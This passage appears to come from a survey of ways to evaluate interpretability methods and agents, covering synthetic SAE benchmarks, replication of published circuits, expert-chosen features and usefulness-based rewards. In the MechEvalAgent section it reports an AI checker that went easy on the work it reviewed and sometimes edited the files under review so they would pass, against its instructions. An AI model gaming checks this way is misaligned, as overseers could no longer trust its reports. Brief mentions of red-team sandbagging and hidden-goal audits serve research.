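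InterpBench networks each do one small task, so they have too few features to be a good test of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a network altogether and generate activations directly. The result is closer to a language model in the number of features and how they overlap, but it contains no computation, so it can't test methods for finding circuits. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and produces each list of activations as follows:

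1. **Directions.** Each feature has a fixed random direction. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the features have to overlap, which is called superposition. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.
2. **Firing.** The program draws a normally distributed random number for each feature, and the feature fires if the number is above a threshold. The most common feature fires 40% of the time, so its threshold is 0.25. The rarest fire 0.05% of the time, so theirs is 3.29. The random numbers are slightly correlated, which makes some features tend to fire together.
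3. **Hierarchy.** Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three generations below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of the four siblings can fire at once. This imitates concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "bird".
4. **Strength.** Each feature that fires gets a random strength, typically around 4 or 5. A child's strength also depends on its parent's.
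5. **Sum.** The activations are a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it didn't fire) and b is a constant.

On average, 34 features fire at once. The SAE is trained only on the sums and must recover the directions from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it a dictionary of 4,096 directions, a quarter of the true number, because they think SAEs for real language models are also too small to hold every feature. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

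### How the scores work

One score is the mean cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones. A matching algorithm pairs each SAE direction with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs. Suppose there are two true features and an SAE with two directions, A and B, with these similarities:

| | True feature 1 | True feature 2 |
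|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Direction B | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Pairing A with feature 1 and B with feature 2 gives (0.95 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.78. The other pairing gives 0.50, so the score is 0.78.

The other score, F1, measures whether the SAE's features fire at the right times. It treats each SAE direction as a detector for the true feature it is most similar to, and two directions may share the same one. With precision P (the share of firings that are right) and recall R (the share of true cases caught),

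F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example, A and B are both closest to feature 1, which fires in, say, 100 of 1,000 samples. A fires 100 times, 90 of them correctly, so P, R and F1 are all 0.9. B fires 150 times, 60 of them correctly, so P = 0.4, R = 0.6 and F1 = 0.48. The SAE's score is the average F1, 0.69. B scores low because it mixes two features, a common fault in SAEs with fewer directions than features.

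The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that its first few directions give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, as do its first few hundred, and so on. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so a simple classifier could read information in the activations that the SAEs didn't fully find without labels.

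*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports a best similarity of 0.78. In a test described in the comments on that post, training reached only about 0.87 even when it was given the true strength of every feature and had to learn only the 4,096 directions. A dictionary containing 4,096 of the true directions would score 1, but it would reconstruct the activations less well than one whose directions mix in some of the 12,288 missing features. So part of the gap between 0.78 and 1 comes from the training objective, and better feature detection wouldn't close that part.

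Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each from what is left, reconstructed the activations best but had poor similarity and F1. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the true features even less well, because they relied on accidental overlaps between directions. On a real language model, where the true features aren't known, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

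### What a pass or a failure means

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few directions. This may not be true of language models, so an SAE's poor result on one could be due to the assumption failing. SynthSAEBench's activations are built to satisfy the assumption, which rules out that explanation. Gupta and colleagues similarly treat InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, reasoning that a method that can't find circuits in its tiny networks won't give faithful results on the largest models.

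Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because it shows only that a method works when features are linear and have the overlaps, correlations and hierarchies that the designers chose. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". An agent has since raised the F1 score on SynthSAEBench to 0.97, but its changes had given only mixed results on real language models when the work was published.

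Even a failure counts against a method only if the testbed is no harder than a real model in any way that matters to the method. InterpBench may be harder because its gradients are small, and SynthSAEBench may be harder because its features are probably more crowded than a large model's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even with ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions, the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbor would be below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. They chose the higher figure to resemble a billion features in a model with about two billion parameters. A method that fails only because of crowding might do better on a larger model, and researchers can check this by adding dimensions to the testbed.

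The benchmark reproduces known results, which is some evidence that it is realistic. As in tests with real language models, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAEs. However, the designers included hierarchy and correlation because SAEs were known to struggle with them, so some of the agreement is unsurprising.

### Correct answers that the designers didn't plant

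It is harder to score a method that finds something real that isn't in the answer key. Lindner and colleagues took a sorting network compiled with Tracr and tried to make it more realistic by training it to use fewer dimensions. The original network used a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store the position as a single number. A method that reported this correctly would have been marked wrong under the compiler's labels. They discovered the change only because they compared the two networks layer by layer.

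The answer key can also be too narrow even when the testbed works as intended. In SynthSAEBench, for example, a method might describe four siblings, of which at most one can fire, as one variable with five values, one for each sibling and one for none. That would be a true and arguably simpler description of how the data arise, but it would get no credit for finding the four separate directions. Scoring predictions about interventions could reduce this problem. For example, a method could be tested on how the sorting network's output would change if a researcher altered the stored position. Any description that led to correct predictions would then get credit.

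That wouldn't help with structures that the testbed doesn't contain. Some features in real language models appear to be circular, which could suit something like the days of the week, where Sunday leads back to Monday. SynthSAEBench has no circular features, so it correctly penalizes any method that reports finding one there. But it also gives no credit for the ability to find them in real models, so an agent trying to raise the score would have no reason to keep that ability.

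### Using many different testbeds

The natural response is to build testbeds with different assumptions and trust the methods that do well on most of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started doing this by varying the strength of the correlations, the depth of the family trees and how often features fire. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead on similarity and F1 in most versions, but the simplest type of SAE had the best similarity when the strength of each feature varied a lot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that form curved surfaces or regions, although they expect SAEs to be difficult to evaluate on curved ones. A commenter on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* proposed having a second agent search for settings within reasonable limits that make a new method fail.

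An SAE that does best on one testbed can fail on another, so using a single testbed can give false confidence about which SAE to choose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a testbed with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Matryoshka SAEs, the best on SynthSAEBench, recovered almost none of that testbed's true features, while TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings.

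The same is true when researchers use a testbed to check another evaluator. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs trained on real language models. One SAEBench test starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers delete the SAE features associated with gender. Chanin built a synthetic version of this test and included an SAE that was perfect by construction. The perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

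This is a good use of planted answers, because tests on real models could not have included an SAE known to be perfect. But the correlation between the test's scores and true similarity ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the synthetic data. Some of that range is noise, because Chanin ran each variant only once. Even so, a researcher who picked the most favourable variant would have concluded that the test was excellent. Chanin also couldn't check SAEBench's test of written explanations this way, because synthetic features have no meaning that a person could put into words.

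Using varied testbeds therefore protects against relying on one bad assumption, but researchers must still decide which testbed to trust when two give different results. That depends on which is more like a real model, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing how SAEs train on different kinds of synthetic data with how they train on language models, which could help rule out some assumptions. But this comparison can't cover possibilities that nobody has thought of, and they consider these "unknown unknowns" the most important limitation of synthetic data.

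A trained language model may also have no single correct explanation. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth. Every testbed here has one because its designers wrote it down. If several descriptions fit a trained language model equally well, researchers couldn't infer from a method's high score on planted answers which description it would give them, or whether that description would be useful.

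## Scoring agents by agreement with human experts

For ordinary language models, the closest thing to an answer key is experts' existing work on them. Replication-based evaluation counts an agent as right if it reproduces an explanation published by experts or picks the feature they picked. This takes little extra work because the experts have already done theirs, and it tests agents on real networks, which testbeds with planted structure can't do.

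Scoring agents by agreement with human experts assumes that the experts are right and that the agent can reach the same answer only by studying the network, but either assumption could be false.

### Reproducing six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* collects six published circuit analyses. In each, people had worked out what the circuit's components do and grouped them by role.

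| Task | Network | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms (completing "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer") | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects (recalling which object was which colour) | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
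| Entity tracking (recalling which object is in which box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a circuit's components and 20 prompts, and had to explain each component separately. It could look at which words an attention head attends to, patch activations from one prompt into another, or use the logit lens to see which next words a component's output favours. In each round the agent read the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. On average it took 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups.

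To score an explanation, GPT-5 chose the closest match among the circuit's published descriptions. The explanation counted as correct if that description belonged to the component's own group. A separate score, computed without a judge, measured how much the agent's groups overlapped with the published ones.

The agent did fairly well on these scores, although it didn't consistently match the experts. A much simpler one-shot baseline did about as well. In that baseline, Claude received a fixed set of results for ten prompts and wrote its explanation in a single pass, without being able to run anything else.

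So either the agent's own experiments were useless or the scores couldn't reflect what they added. The second explanation is at least partly right. While studying head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) in GPT-2 Small, the agent wrote sentences about companies to test whether the head worked only for people. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and doesn't respond to companies. The published description doesn't mention this distinction, so finding it couldn't raise the score.

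Choosing among a few descriptions is also a coarse test. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the feed-forward layers and the other all the attention heads. Anyone who knew each component's type could sort them perfectly without running an experiment.

### When the published answer is doubtful

The published analysis of Pythia-160M labels head 2.6 a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. This doesn't quite refute the label, which describes what the head does in only one kind of sentence, but it does make the label a poor standard for marking an agent wrong.

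The entity-tracking analysis has a bigger problem. It labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object that belongs to the box in question. The researchers tested each head on 500 examples. According to their figures, 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in fewer than half the examples, and one did so in 2%. For five heads, the output favoured a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time.

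The 40 heads might still fetch the value together, with some contributing only a little. In that case "value fetcher" would describe the group but not every head in it, and scoring an agent's explanation of each head against that label would be a mistake.

Experts also contradict one another. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. An agent that agreed with one of the first two papers would lose marks if the other were the answer key.

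Disagreement with an expert is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is wrong. It is more useful as a reason to run another experiment, which is how the researchers found the problem with head 2.6.

### When the agent already knows the answer

Agreement can be weak evidence too, because the models behind the agents may have been trained on the papers. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small without tools or web access. Its answer put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the same groups as the published list. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit.

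This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms. It also got some heads wrong, even though it could list them correctly when asked directly. So an imperfect score doesn't prove that an agent worked out the answer itself.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its evidence. Whenever it ran an experiment on this circuit, they shuffled a copy of the results and gave it a mixture of the two:

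(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially. An agent relying only on its memory of the paper would have been equally accurate at every α, so memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to "Anna" and 5% to each of four other words, and the shuffle moves the 80% to "salt". At α = 0.7, "Anna" gets 27.5% and "salt" gets 57.5%, which would be misleading in a single prompt. But if the shuffle picks a different word each time, the correct name will still stand out over ten prompts. The experiment can't establish whether the agent saw the pattern through the noise or filled in the gaps from memory, and the researchers ran it on only one of the six circuits.

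Guessing is harder to rule out. When researchers asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, it said it didn't know of a circuit by that name, but then described a mechanism broadly like the published one. Few kinds of circuit have been studied in detail, so an agent that knows the field has few plausible answers to choose from.

One remedy is to test agents on analyses published after their training data ends, but each new generation of models will have been trained on more of them. Unpublished analyses would stay usable for longer, but somebody would have to pay experts to produce them and then keep them secret, so replication would no longer be cheap.

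### Swapping heads to check a grouping

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a score that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between two heads is

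distance = ½ (√JSD after swapping where they attend + √JSD after swapping what they pass on)

measured over 40 prompts. A silhouette score then shows whether a grouping puts similar heads together. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which runs from −1 to 1. If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, for example, s is 0.2. The score for a grouping is the average over all its heads.

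| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The greater-than circuit is missing, presumably because all its attention heads belong to one group. On three of the other five circuits, the groups from the agent's best run were more coherent than the experts'. This doesn't prove that the agent's groups are better, but a score based on agreement with the experts would have penalized the agent for every difference.

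The swap test checks only whether heads belong together, so an agent could group three heads correctly, get their function completely wrong and still receive a perfect score. In the entity-tracking result, for example, the published groups score a fairly good 0.17 even though many of the value fetchers don't fit their description.

A short distance can also be misleading. If two heads both have very little effect on the output, swapping them will change little, whatever they do. And two heads could do the same job in different layers but depend on different inputs, so swapping them might change the output a lot.

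The researchers checked the metric by testing whether more coherent groupings agreed more with the published ones. They did for four of the circuits, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74, but for Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03. This check is a little circular, since it relies on the same expert analyses that the study had questioned. The researchers describe the metric as a proof of concept. It may be most useful for choosing between several runs of the same agent, which varied a lot.

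### Finding the feature an expert would choose

*SAEScientist-Bench*, from September 2026, compares agents with experts on a narrower job. An agent receives a concept, such as "text in Portuguese" or "job postings", and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a public SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers. The agent writes its own test texts, sees which features they activate, and then submits one.

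The benchmark's designers then score that feature in three ways. The first is how prominent it is. In each of the benchmark's texts about the concept, they rank all the features by how strongly they activate, and they compare the submitted feature's average position with that of a reference feature chosen by experts:

rank = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

A feature as prominent as the expert's gets 100, and a more prominent one gets more than 100. The second score is selectivity, or how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts:

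selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

so chance gives 0 and perfect separation gives 100. The third is steering. The designers steer Gemma with the feature while it answers ordinary requests, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the answers. They compare this rating, T_feature, with the ratings for an unsteered model and for a random direction of the same size:

steering = 100 × max(0, T_feature − max(T_unsteered, T_random)) / 4

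The overall score is the average of the three. Here are the expert reference and four of the ten agents:

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

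Kimi K3 has the best overall score, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 is smaller than the variation between Kimi K3's runs. The agents score close to the expert on selectivity but far below the expert on steering, where the best agent, Grok 4.6, gets little more than half the expert's score.

The selectivity gap is probably smaller than it looks. The designers checked the expert features on the same texts they later used for scoring, except where a public preset already existed. The agents never saw those texts. Each task has eight texts about the concept and 12 others, which makes 96 pairs, and putting one pair in the wrong order lowers the score by about two points. The six-point gap between Kimi K3 and the expert is therefore about three pairs per task.

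The steering gap is much larger, but that comparison isn't quite equal either. The designers chose a steering strength for an agent's feature that kept Gemma's answers coherent on five practice prompts, while they used a strength fixed beforehand for the expert's feature.

The agents' records show that some of their mistakes were real. In one run, Claude Opus 5 designed the right test for a "Portuguese" feature but misread the result, and submitted the feature even though it had activated more strongly on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). The same model did better on another task, where it found a feature that responded to sentences about cats, tried it on "Copycat killer", got an even stronger response and rejected the feature for detecting the letters "cat".

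### When an agent beats the expert

GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the benchmark's texts perfectly and scored 88.75 for steering, compared with 85.00 for the expert's feature. But its overall score was only 64, compared with the expert's 95, because its rank score was low. Its average position was about 643rd out of 131,072, which is in the top 0.5%, but the expert's was 13th, so its rank score was 100 × 26 / 655.6, or roughly 4.

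A rank score like this depends on the expert's feature as much as on the agent's. The same agent feature, with an average position of 20th, would score 67 if the expert's feature were 10th and 133 if the expert's were 40th.

Sol also found a weakness in the expert's reference feature. Its activation was 33.67 on an English passage about the Portuguese language, higher than on either of the Portuguese passages in the same test. Sol's feature didn't respond to the English passage at all. The weakness almost showed up in the benchmark's own texts, where the expert's feature reached 13.0 on an English sentence about Portuguese grammar, just below its weakest response to real Portuguese, 14.4.

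The real estate task is a clearer case. The expert's feature scored 39.4 for steering, while two features that agents found scored 90.0 and 94.4. Gemma also followed its instructions better with either of the agents' features, although one of them made 52.5% of its answers repetitive or incoherent, which the steering score doesn't measure. None of nine runs by three agents chose the expert's feature, so all nine would have failed if the benchmark had only checked for a match with the expert's choice.

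The expert features are good choices made by a sensible procedure, but they aren't the best available on every measure. A high selectivity or steering score shows that a feature does something measurable in this model. Scoring below the expert's feature is less informative, because a different expert might have chosen another one. Where possible, it seems better to score features by what they do and use the expert's choices only for comparison.

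### Circuits that no paper has explained

Khan and colleagues used planted circuits, which have no well-known published explanation for an agent to recall. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. HyVE often recovered the planted role, but a correct answer shows little about how an agent reached it.

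On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, which ran the same model but without a fixed procedure. Both worked out the network's overall task about 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed the activations, and in the other four it inferred the task without loading the network, because the example inputs and outputs revealed too much.

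Removing HyVE's testing stage altogether had a similarly modest effect. The share of components given the right type of role fell from 79% to 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 74% to 70% with GPT-5.4. An agent trying to raise this score would have little reason to test its hypotheses.

When HyVE ran tests, different models failed at different stages. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned weaker tests, but 93% of its attempts succeeded. A single score for the final answer would hide this difference, which matters to anyone trying to improve the agents.

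Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, which uses it to add three numbers. They first worked out reference roles for its ten components through their own interventions. They deliberately included some components that look important but make little difference when removed. Three people then rated the agents' explanations:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
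|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, by a small margin, and identified the most tasks. On this circuit it was by far the worst, because it often assumed that a component caused the answer if the component's output pointed towards that answer. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that choosing an agent by its score on planted circuits alone is risky.

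This expert reference is also better than a label taken from a paper, because the experts tested each component before writing down its role and included cases that would catch an agent that skipped the causal test. Building it takes more work, but an evaluator could reuse the cases as long as they stayed out of training data.

### Checking the research instead of the answer

MechEvalAgent, from Bai and colleagues, doesn't compare an agent's conclusion with an expert's. It takes the whole project, including the plan, code, data and report, and goes through a checklist with three parts:

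- **Coherence.** The code has to follow the plan, the conclusions have to match the results, and the effects have to be large enough to matter.
- **Reproducibility.** The code has to run, and a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the report has to get the same results, to within 5%.
- **Generalisability.** The finding has to hold in at least one new example and one new model, and any new method has to work on a similar task.

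Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Agents had produced ten by replicating published work and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were human researchers' published code. MechEvalAgent checked each project three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed all three times.

MechEvalAgent's agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45% when it couldn't run code or could see only the report. In one project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. The correct figure was better for the agent's conclusion, so a reader checking the report for exaggeration would have had no reason to suspect an error.

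In a project on unanswerable questions, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but in its own results, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The human reviewer noted only that the justification was insufficient. The project's research question has no published answer, so a replication test couldn't have assessed the project.

The human researchers' projects passed 79% of the checks on average, only slightly more than the agents' replications (75%) and their work on open questions (76%). One published project lacked the code for two of its experiments, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open. Many of the failures were minor, such as a block of code that crashed before a later block fixed the problem, and they don't show that the published conclusions are false. But they are another reason to check published work before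 using it as an answer key.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, so it missed nearly a quarter. In one case it missed, an agent had presented a figure as an average over a whole task when it came from the translation part alone. The human reviews are also a limited standard, because only one person reviewed each project and all three reviewers were among the paper's authors.

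The checker is also biased. It tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to treat ambiguities in the checklist as grounds for a pass. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked any changes, which protects the files but doesn't make the checker's judgement stricter.

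A pass can show that the experiments exist, that they run, and that the conclusions more or less follow from them, but not that they were the right experiments. An agent could report a correlation accurately, with working code and error bars, and never test whether the component causes anything.

Generalisability comes closest to testing whether an explanation is true, since the checker has to use the finding to predict something new. But the standard was low, because the checker had up to three tries at finding a suitable model or dataset and needed only one successful example. Sometimes it only confirmed that the early layers of another model did roughly the same thing, which the human experts considered insufficient. All 20 of the agents' projects passed, including the indirect object replication whose results contradicted its own conclusion.

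## Scoring methods by their usefulness on downstream tasks

A developer auditing a new model mostly wants to know what it will do, and an interpretability method is worth having if it helps answer that. Researchers can score a method by its usefulness on downstream tasks, which are practical problems such as predicting a model's behaviour or finding a hidden goal. Scoring this way requires correct answers about the model's behaviour but not about its internal structure, so it works on ordinary networks and doesn't depend on experts having explained them correctly.

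### Why success on the task isn't enough

An agent that succeeds with a method might have succeeded without it, so usefulness has to be a comparison:

usefulness = performance with the method − best black-box performance at the same cost

A method's usefulness depends partly on how much computing power, money or investigator time it takes. If a method predicts a model's behaviour with 85% accuracy after a day of computation, but sampling the model's answers for a day gives 90%, the method isn't useful for that task.

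Raw success on a task proves little about an interpretability method, as activation oracles show. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Suppose auditors give an oracle the activations from 100 transcripts and ask whether the model is hiding something from the user, and the oracle gets 85 right. In many of the transcripts, the model has just written something like "no need to mention the failed test", and an ordinary language model that reads the text also gets 85 right. The oracle does no better than the ordinary model, so its usefulness on this task is zero. Its success rate doesn't show whether it is detecting an intention or just reconstructing the text.

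*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle answers by paraphrasing the text near the activation it is given. Oracles can do this because most of their training consists of predicting words near a given activation. Their answers were also often too vague to prove wrong, and when pressed for specifics, they confidently made things up.

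### A reward based on usefulness

Pfau's proposal in *Prospects for alignment automation* turns usefulness into a reward that agents could try to raise. It involves a target model, an R&D agent that invents methods and an execution agent that applies them:

1. The R&D agent develops a method using a set of training tasks.
2. The method processes the target model once and stores the result, much as a researcher might train an SAE and save it. The method has no information at this stage about the tasks that will determine its score.
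3. The execution agent attempts each held-out task twice, once without the method and once with the stored result. A counter records how much computation each attempt uses.
4. The reward for a task depends on how much accuracy the method added and how much computation it saved. The method's score is the average over the held-out tasks.
5. Training adjusts the R&D agent towards methods that score higher, and the cycle repeats. The search keeps the best method it has found so far.

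In Pfau's notation, the overall reward is

R = E_{t∼T} [ R_t ( E_{x∼t} [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

where I is the method, v is the stored result from step 2, x is an example from task t, R_t is the scoring rule for that task and E stands for an average. A simple scoring rule that charges for computation linearly, as Pfau's does, is

R_t = (a₁ − a₀) + λ(c₀ − c₁) / c₀

where a₀ and c₀ are the execution agent's accuracy and computation without the method, a₁ and c₁ are the same quantities with it, and λ sets how much saved computation is worth. Here are some invented results for two methods on two held-out tasks:

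| | Task 1 accuracy | Task 1 computation | Task 2 accuracy | Task 2 computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 60% | 100 | 70% | 100 |
| Method A | 75% | 150 | 80% | 140 |
| Method B | 62% | 30 | 70% | 40 |

With λ = 0.2, method A scores 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 on task 1 and 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 on task 2, an average of 0.035. Method B scores 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16 and 0 + 0.12 = 0.12, an average of 0.14, even though it adds almost no accuracy. With λ = 0.05, A averages about 0.10 and B about 0.04. The ranking flips when λ is just over 0.10, which is why Pfau worries that the trade-off may need precise tuning. Someone searching one model for a dangerous goal would probably prefer A, while someone monitoring millions of conversations would prefer B.

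Hiding the tasks in step 2 stops the R&D agent from building a separate trick for each one. For example, a probe that detects whether a model is about to write insecure code might do very well on a training task about code but would not help with a held-out task about jailbreaks. Pfau notes that some probes could still earn a reward, such as one that measures the model's confidence on any subject. That seems right, since such a probe would measure a general property of the model.

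The score doesn't count the resources used in step 2. This makes sense if people will reuse the stored result many times, but it could mislead someone planning a single audit. If processing the model takes 10,000 units and saves 70 units per question, it takes 143 questions to reach a net saving.

A bigger problem is that the procedure compares a method only with what the execution agent does by default, whereas Pfau wants tasks on which the best white-box method beats the best black-box one. A method could earn a high reward by giving the agent a better way to prompt the model, without using the model's internals. To prevent this, the evaluators would have to give the execution agent the best black-box tools available in both attempts.

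### Choosing about 25 tasks

Predicting how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to a model's success at coding seems to meet Pfau's three conditions: the prediction takes a lot of work, checking it takes little, and knowledge of the model's internals makes the task easier. The quantity to predict is each example's Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding that example, across all possible orders of adding the examples.

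With ten examples, computing the values exactly means testing the model on all 1,024 possible subsets, so predicting the behaviour by experiment takes a lot of compute. Checking is automatic because the model's code either passes its tests or doesn't. The internals could help because they may show which examples the model uses. However, if enough methods are tested on the same stored answers, one will eventually fit them by luck, so the evaluators would need to compute new answers from time to time.

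Pfau also suggests predicting how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, whether a jailbreak that works on some requests will work on others, and when in a response the model becomes 90% confident of its final answer. In another task, a red team would modify a model so that it deliberately underperforms on some inputs, and a blue team would use white-box methods to counteract the change.

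Pfau's estimate of 25 tasks isn't based on a calculation. The tasks have to cover three groups: training tasks for developing methods, validation tasks for choosing between them, and test tasks that nobody uses until the end. The test tasks are necessary because the search picks whichever method did best on the validation tasks, and after thousands of attempts, that method's score is probably partly due to luck.

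A split of 15, 5 and 5 would leave only five tasks for the final test. Suppose one method's lead over another varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error over five tasks is then 0.1/√5, or about 0.045, so a true lead of 0.15 would be clear, but one of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Twenty-five tasks therefore seem enough to detect a major advance, but not to guide the small improvements that hill-climbing usually depends on.

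### SAEBench and misleading proxy metrics

Research on SAEs shows what can happen when a field chases a convenient number. Most new SAE designs aimed to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether this made SAEs better in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and scored them on eight measures:

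| Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model still predicts text well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | An LLM judge can use a description of a feature to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | One feature is enough to classify texts by a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | A feature such as "starts with S" has no arbitrary exceptions |
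| RAVEL | Changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few features removes a classifier's bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting one concept's features doesn't affect classifiers for other concepts |

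Loss recovered is the usual measure of reconstruction. It is

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the language model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95.

With fewer than 100 active features, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types on reconstruction. But in the typical range of 40 to 200 active features, they did best on five of the other measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

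Dictionary size had a similar effect. Increasing it from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability for every type, but for most types it made absorption worse and bias harder to remove with a fixed number of deletions.

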